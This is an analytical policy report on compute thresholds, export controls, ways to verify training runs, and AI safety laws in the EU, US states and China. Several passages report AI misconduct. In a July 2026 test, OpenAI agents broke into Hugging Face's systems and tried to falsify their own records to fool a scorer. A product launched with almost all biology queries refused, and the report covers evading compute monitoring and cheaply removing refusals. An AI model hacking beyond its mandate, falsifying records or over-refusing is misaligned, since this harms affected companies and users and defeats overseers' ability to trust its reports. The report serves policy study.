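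"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Large training runs never use all of their chips' maximum speed. At 40% of it, those H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, and more than 50 years to match the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore allows a single data center to train a modest model but not a frontier one.

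The limit covers one data center or several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and work as one. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, but it would be difficult to train one model across all ten without making them count as linked.

Smuggling is a more immediate weakness. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, according to data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to electricity, that would be nearly a million H100s. This conversion is crude, but even a tenth as many would be enough for a frontier training run.

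The controls have probably still left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. This is only one site, and the controls aren't the only cause of Huawei's difficulties in making chips. But the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only several months behind the best closed ones in August. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and more efficient training could each help explain why the lag was so small despite the large difference in hardware. The shortage may limit how many customers and agents a Chinese company can serve more than it limits how good the company's best model is.

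### Proposals for a cap

No government has capped the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify limits. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would each ban runs above 10^27 and regulate those above 10^25.

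The two most permissive proposals would also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti's limit is 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. At full speed, a cluster that size would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain most developers long before the cap did. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about four months. New Carlisle would exceed Aguirre's limit sevenfold if the whole site counted as one cluster.

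A fixed cap would also start to affect the industry quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year, though Epoch AI has not identified one that did. A government that adopted even the loosest of these caps might therefore have to tell several companies to stop training models at a scale they already use.

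### Which models are over the line?

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins. The standard formula is

C = 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights after the error takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

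For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below California's 10^26. The developer could get below the EU's threshold by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and probably produce a slightly weaker model.

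The formula works well when a developer publishes both numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching the figure in Epoch AI's database. But many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N must count only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its main training run comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

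Most leading developers publish neither number, so outsiders have to estimate training computation from a model's test scores. Epoch AI tried this on models whose training computation it already knew and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to follow a trend but not to enforce a law. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

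Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list from about mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) both forecast rapid growth in the number of such models.

| Threshold | Counted around mid-2025 | Forecast for the start of 2027 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 33, plus up to 22 uncertain cases | no figure | 103 to 306 |
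| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | about 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 | 45 to 148 |

The count is out of date: it includes no models from 2026 and omits even Grok 4. It also leaves out later versions built on the same training run, which a law might treat as separate models. The forecasts for 2027 cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable. Still, in both forecasts, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate. A regulator able to study 33 models closely might not be able to do the same for 300.

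A threshold could instead rise with the computation used to train the largest model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the number of models trained with at least a tenth of that computation will stay at about 15 a year. That would be a manageable workload, but a moving threshold would exempt older and smaller models as soon as larger ones were trained, even if the exempted models were dangerous enough to justify the rules.

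### Does more computation mean more capability?

Computation is a reasonable proxy for capability because a model's ability to predict text improves fairly steadily with the computation and data used in pretraining. Developers rely on this pattern when they decide to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Caputo points out that it also lets governments roughly anticipate what the next model will be able to do by watching a few large companies.

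As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better methods alone improve models as much as a threefold increase in computation. At that rate, a developer could match the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, that a company below the EU's threshold could compete with the leading developers.

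Reinforcement learning complicates the measurement of training computation, because much of its computation goes into producing attempts at problems rather than learning from a fixed text. Brundage and colleagues cite the early focus on pretraining computation as a proxy that went wrong, because this later training has become more important. Lawmakers can correct part of the problem by counting all training computation. The EU's threshold refers to cumulative training computation, and California's includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. But outsiders find the total harder to estimate. Epoch AI gave no figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3, partly because their test scores reflect extra computation during use as well as training.

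The thresholds do not count that extra computation at all, which makes it a bigger gap in the rules. Ansari suggests that a skill requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but the Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 results that Goemans and colleagues describe suggest a similar effect. Running models is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

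Export controls have an advantage over thresholds because they can limit the scale of some misuse even when someone else trained the model. A company that wants to run a hundred thousand agents at once, for example, needs a lot of chips. But restricting chips can't limit an attack that needs only one good answer from a model.

### Copying a model instead of training one

Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the computation that training requires. Training an existing open-weight model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of a strong model's answers takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A single server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would finish in about a week. Even Scher's proposal would not require a license or monitoring for a run this small.

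The student model is usually weaker than its teacher outside the subjects the teacher's answers cover, so distillation does not fully replace a frontier training run. But someone who wants one skill may not care about the rest. The stronger model's developer can prevent distillation more easily than a chip regulator can, because it can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests. This is one reason Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 covered suspected distillation.

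With an open-weight model, even the developer can't intervene. A compute threshold may impose duties on the company that trained the model, but someone who downloads it doesn't need to train anything and can undo its refusals for a few hundred dollars or less. Ansari cites an argument by Alexander that efficient open-weight models make controls on computing power partly obsolete, because people can use a capable model without going through a few cloud companies. Controls still have some effect because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and someone has to train them first. If chip controls delay that training, they also delay when everyone can download the model.

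Developers might also spread a large training run over many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a limit on training works only if advanced models require large clusters that the authorities monitor, and if models below the limit are not dangerous. Better methods for training over ordinary networks would undermine the monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones, which would make the system more intrusive. Internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data that such a run produces, though a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for the operations directly.

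### Is a threshold meant to do more than sort?

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections but reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Regulators use it to decide which models to look at, and tests then show whether those models are dangerous. Ansari, who lists many ways around thresholds, agrees that they remain useful for this purpose. The European law works roughly this way. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the higher category. The Commission can place a model in that category even if it falls below the threshold.

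A rough filter has advantages. A developer knows the number of FLOP before training begins, when there is no finished model to test, and can plan for the duties that will follow. The European Commission estimates that training a model at its threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so the rules affect almost no universities or small companies. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer has to write a notification and perhaps some reports, which cost little compared with training.

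The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the compute threshold. A filter can miss these unless someone also examines the models it didn't select, which are the ones regulators know least about. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if its staff notice them. Open-weight models are easier to notice because anyone can test them.

The same defense doesn't work for a cap, because a developer whose model crosses a threshold can still show that the model is safe, while a cap would prevent the developer from training it at all. Computation therefore has to be much more closely related to danger to justify a cap than to justify a threshold. Supporters of a cap could answer that nobody knows how to test a sufficiently advanced model reliably, so it would be better not to build one. This argument is serious, but it depends on how dangerous very capable models would be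 in general, since nobody can tell from FLOP alone that one model is more dangerous than another of the same size.

### A limit on everything at once

Limiting computation lowers a model's general ability. If a government halved the computation available for a training run, the resulting model would probably be somewhat worse at writing exploits, but also at medicine, translation and mathematics. Developers can choose which skills to preserve, but a regulator can't do so by counting operations. Token filtering can be far more selective. Rathi and Radford used it to reduce a model's medical knowledge, and a computation cap severe enough to have the same effect would have ruined the model for every other purpose.

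General limits can also miss specialized models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. A lower threshold directs attention to a subject, but it treats a model for designing vaccines the same as one for designing viruses.

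Compute limits hold back a model's abilities across the board, which may make them useful for controlling skills that grow out of general ability. Claude Opus 5 got much better at finding software flaws even though Anthropic left security exercises out of its training. A smaller training run might have prevented this, but it would also have given Anthropic's customers a worse programming assistant.

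### Checking a claim about a training run

All these rules need an accurate count of the computing power used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the regimes it examined relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures, discover undisclosed training runs, or tell whether a developer had evaded the threshold through distillation or by splitting its training among several locations.

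Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- The developer keeps a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way, known as checkpoints.
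- Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

An inspector then picks chips at random, reads their logs and asks the developer to show which declared training run produced each snapshot. A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden run.

An inspector can detect a forbidden run by checking a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips worked on the run, 300 random inspections would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. At New Carlisle, 1% would be 7,000 H100s' worth of computing power, enough to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, in three months at 40% of maximum speed. If only 0.1% of the chips took part, the inspector would need about 3,000 inspections for the same chance of finding one,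 but the forbidden run would also be a tenth the size.

The calculation assumes that the chips' records are accurate. The owner of a data center has the chips for years and might alter the software that writes the logs, or replace a chip's records before an inspection. If it can do this reliably, neither 300 nor 3,000 inspections would find anything. The calculation also assumes that the inspector can sample from all the chips. If smuggled hardware equivalent to nearly a million H100s is in places that inspectors don't know about, even a perfect sample of the declared chips would not detect it.

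Even if a snapshot matches, the developer may have described the run incorrectly. To check this, the inspector takes one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer has lied about 50 of them. Repeating 59 stretches chosen at random would give the inspector about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. For the model with 100 billion weights, this would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or three weeks on 1,000 H100s, which is a lot of computation but much less than repeating the whole run. The comparison has to allow for small differences because chips don't always round numbers in the same way, and a dishonest developer might try to hide changes within that allowance.

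### Proving what a model learned from

In the same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud described "proofs of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, intended to let a developer show which data produced a particular set of weights. Such a proof would help a company support a claim that it had filtered virology out of its corpus.

The protocol adds two safeguards to the repeated training. First, the developer must commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting weights, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. Second, the inspector tests how well each checkpoint predicts different texts. Because models briefly memorize recent training data, a checkpoint should predict text from the latest stretch of training unusually well compared with text it has not yet reached. This advantage will be missing for documents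 that the developer lists but never used. In experiments, the checks caught every attack known from earlier research on such proofs, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

Little of this has become a working inspection system. Some of the components exist, including chips that can certify what software they are running, and the OpenMined trials tested related technology on small systems. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found that commercial products already contain the technical basis for 15. That finding does not show that the technology can withstand a determined opponent, and none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* focus on verification and do not specify the size of any cap.

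Even with a complete proof that a model learned from a particular corpus, somebody would still have to search that corpus for hazardous documents, including those that discuss a subject without using its usual terms. A few extra documents might also go unnoticed if the developer added them to a stretch of training that the inspector didn't repeat. The proof would cover the weights as they were when training ended, so a customer would need separate evidence that the company was serving that model. The proof also wouldn't measure the model's skills. Two models with equally well-documented training might differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them, so an inspector would have to test both.

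## What do laws require developers to test and show?

Few governments have the legal power to test a developer's model themselves. The European Union has given that power to the European Commission's AI Office. American states mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In China, a company must show that its chatbot meets fixed pass rates before the public can use it.

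The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). China's main technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, took effect in November 2025.

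| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of smaller ones that the Commission selects | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that offer generative AI to the public |
| What they must test | Large-scale risks, using state-of-the-art methods | Whatever their own frameworks promise | Training data, answers and refusals |
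| Who tests | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the AI Office can run its own tests | The developer; in Illinois, an auditor also checks compliance every year from 2028 | The company or a firm it hires, and regulators |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the risk reports | The framework and summaries of risk assessments; in Illinois, also a redacted audit report | The names of approved services |
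| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Suspension of the service |
| Rules on training | Developers must document their data and how they filtered it | None on data or methods | Limits on harmful material in the training data |

### Who has to comply?

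The state laws are similar because New York's legislators rewrote theirs to match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten law has no such ban, and neither do the laws in California and Illinois.

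In all three states, the full set of duties applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or any test results. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue could therefore train the world's most capable model without explaining how it tested the model.

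The state laws cover a company's use of its own models before release more fully than the EU's rules do. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

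China's rules also exempt models that the public can't use, but they set no minimum size. A small public chatbot may therefore need approval even though a far more capable model that is used only inside a laboratory does not.

### Tests that companies design themselves

None of the state laws names a test or sets a pass mark. SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, protections, the use of outside testers and security for unreleased weights. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to describe the same subjects "in detail", which gives the state better grounds to object to a vague framework.

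When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The assessments cover catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

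The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exception makes sense for a model that repeats a textbook, but it is harder to apply to a model that finds and connects facts from a hundred scattered papers, because the combination may not be public even if each fact is.

Developers therefore write most of the rules they have to follow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, described this as the basis of SB 53 when her committee considered the bill in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes her as saying that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them. The committee had just added mandatory outside audits to the bill, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

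A dispute a few months later showed how difficult it can be to enforce a company's own promises. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026). If that defense works, companies have little reason to write their frameworks clearly.

A company also has a reason to promise less, since it can be fined only for breaking the promises it makes. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. In late February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and nothing in the law prevented this.

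The EU sets a higher standard for the tests themselves. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw out a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. A company that gave its model only one attempt at each question, without tools, would probably not meet this standard.

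Each signatory to the Code decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. The Code improves the evidence for release decisions but doesn't set a level of risk above which a model must not be released.

### Why did the Hugging Face attack go unreported?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of incident, and three of them clearly don't cover this attack.

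| What a developer must report | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, changes to or unauthorized access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No; it was an autonomous cyberattack, but far too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

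The fourth category excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. METR found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, which suggests deception. But they did so mainly to fool the automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The parties could also dispute whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow could not have considered them.

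The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach had to be reported under any of the three state laws. New York and Illinois use the same four incident categories as California. Their reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents in those categories.

In most cases, then, the law requires a report only after a disaster, although lawmakers wanted early warning. An attack that hurts nobody can still show that a model can and will break into computers, and a regulator would learn more from ten reports of such attacks than from one report after a catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

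Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories have five days to send an initial report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the breach caused no injuries or enormous losses. That rule fits the attack much better than one that requires such harm, though it is unclear how far it applies to an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. It applies more clearly to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

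A reporting deadline helps only if the developer's monitoring catches the incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

### Who checks the developer's work?

Signatories of the EU Code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. Specialist evaluators are scarce, so companies may well be able to use the second exception in good faith.

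The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. American state officials have no comparable power. But models don't need the office's approval before release, so most will reach the market based on tests that their developers arranged.

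Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

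The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and its duties to publish, not whether the model is dangerous. A company that commits only to weak tests in its framework and runs them properly could get an entirely favorable audit. An auditor might still catch a company that skipped a promised test or misreported its results, which outsiders could hardly discover otherwise.

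Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audits as premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop what is missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The trade groups are right about what is missing now, but even without an industry-wide standard for how safe a model should be, an auditor can already check whether a company has kept its own written promises.

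California's legislature passed one measure to develop standards for auditors and another to create a state register of them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition.

A proposal before the Massachusetts Senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the models themselves for potential catastrophic risks, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports. This schedule suits the pace of releases much better than annual audits, since a leading developer may release several new models in a year. But the shorter interval could also push evaluators toward quick, standard tests, as Anthropic found when it tested its own models every three months.

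Bauer-Kahan introduced a more ambitious bill in California on December 7, 2026. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes it:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.
- The duty to report incidents would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
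- A company would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue.

The last change would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales. Having the state assign evaluators would also address the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because a company could not choose or dismiss its evaluators. The state would still have to find enough qualified people, and it would compete for them with the companies they would evaluate.

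### What can outsiders see, and what does a violation cost?

All three state laws let a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers learn that material is missing but can't check it, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

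In Illinois, even state officials may not see the auditor's full report. The law entitles the attorney general and the emergency agency to a copy "with redactions". Another clause protects any unredacted copy they hold, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the law doesn't require companies to provide one.

The public sees even less about incidents. Reports to the state are exempt from public records laws, and officials will publish only anonymous totals once a year. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027. It could be very short because the threshold for a reportable incident is high.

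Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

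New York is adding staff to enforce its RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services will register large developers and charge them for the cost of supervision. In November 2026 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California's fine would have little effect on a developer's decision about whether to delay a profitable release, though the risk of a public lawsuit over safety might matter a good deal. The EU's fine is large enough to influence that decision by itself.

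### What was the model trained on?

The state laws require developers to disclose almost nothing about training. A large developer must describe risk assessments, results, intended uses and restrictions in its release report, but it can omit the model's training data. If Anthropic had left cybersecurity practice out of Claude Opus 5's training, none of these rules would clearly have required it to say so. The Illinois General Assembly does require companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare claims about different models.

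EU law requires much more documentation. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must record and give the AI Office on request, including where the training data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. For models with systemic risk, the record must also describe fine-tuning and other changes to the model. An official investigating a company's claim that it filtered virology out of its training data could therefore ask for the details, which no American state official can currently demand under these laws.

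In the EU, developers publish a summary of their training data based on the Commission's template. It lists the main data sets and the internet domains that supplied the most text, but not which documents a filter removed. The Code of Practice mentions data filtering, trained refusals and classifiers as possible protections. A developer may rely on classifiers alone if it can justify the remaining risk.

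China's standard sets numerical limits on the training data itself. Before collecting text from a source, a company has to examine a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It then checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The tests of the finished model are just as specific:

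- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tries at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, many of them close to sensitive subjects. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is asked.

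Formally, this is a recommended standard, but companies follow it because they must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public.

Most of the 31 risks the standard lists concern the content a model generates, such as text that incites subversion, promotes discrimination or violates someone's privacy. The standard therefore regulates propensities much more than capabilities. A model with a dangerous capability could still pass if it reliably refused requests to use it.

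The data limits are also too loose to keep out a dangerous skill. In the invented corpus described earlier, 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents were hazardous. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about four of them, and the standard allows 160 unacceptable items in a sample that size. The company could pass without filtering anything. The limit may be enough to reduce offensive or politically unwelcome output, but a model can learn a rare technical subject from a tiny fraction of its data.

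Still, the standard shows that a government can write rules about training data that an inspector can apply. It also limits excessive refusals, which none of the Western laws does. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A similar rule for biology would have made the company narrow its classifier before launch.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 takes its "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a state-commissioned study. The best recent defense of the approach is *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing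 evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

The history of safety testing supports part of this argument. If California had written a fixed list of tests into law in 2023, many of them would have been too easy for Anthropic's models by early 2026. A legal requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation would have stayed in force after the company stopped believing this was the right measure. Companies can revise a framework in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law.

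California has so far relied on developers' own accounts much more than it has verified them. State officials can read what a developer publishes and sends them, but SB 53 doesn't let them test a model, and it requires no auditor they could question. The most informative AI incident of the law's first year led to no compulsory report. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it and invite investigators. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation, better information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development, but they still regard the law as a critical first step. Several people who worked on their report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office.

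Critics on the other side say the rules burden developers. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The direct cost of the American laws, at least, does not seem heavy. The basic audit that Brundage and colleagues price at $300,000 to $600,000 would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.1% of that revenue, and the leading developers already published frameworks and system cards voluntarily. The objection is stronger where companies face different rules in every state, or where a regulator could stop their work.

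A new California bill, the ASSURE Act, would let the state's emergency office order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and would let the same office cap the share that goes to frontier research. Until now, California had chosen disclosure over "control or capability restrictions", according to the research institute Brookings.

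An office that can stop a training run needs to know when to do so, and SB 53 has so far given California little of that knowledge. The embedded evaluators in the ASSURE Act could provide it, so the power to intervene is easier to defend with them than without them. Both bills could conflict with draft legislation in Congress that would override state laws on model development for three years.

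## What has the US federal government done about model releases?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market by placing export controls on them, although no law had been written for that purpose. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The other federal steps that year asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, and the government kept some of the most important details secret.

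| Date in 2026 | Step | Compulsory for developers? | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Three developers agree to early government testing | No | An announcement, without test results |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 sets up reviews before release | No | The order, but not the test or the threshold |
| June 12 to 30 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | The government's letter, once Bloomberg had published it |
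| By the end of June | Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | No | Press reports |
| August 3 | White House declares its review framework complete | No | Press reports |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | No | The full text |

### Early access for government testers

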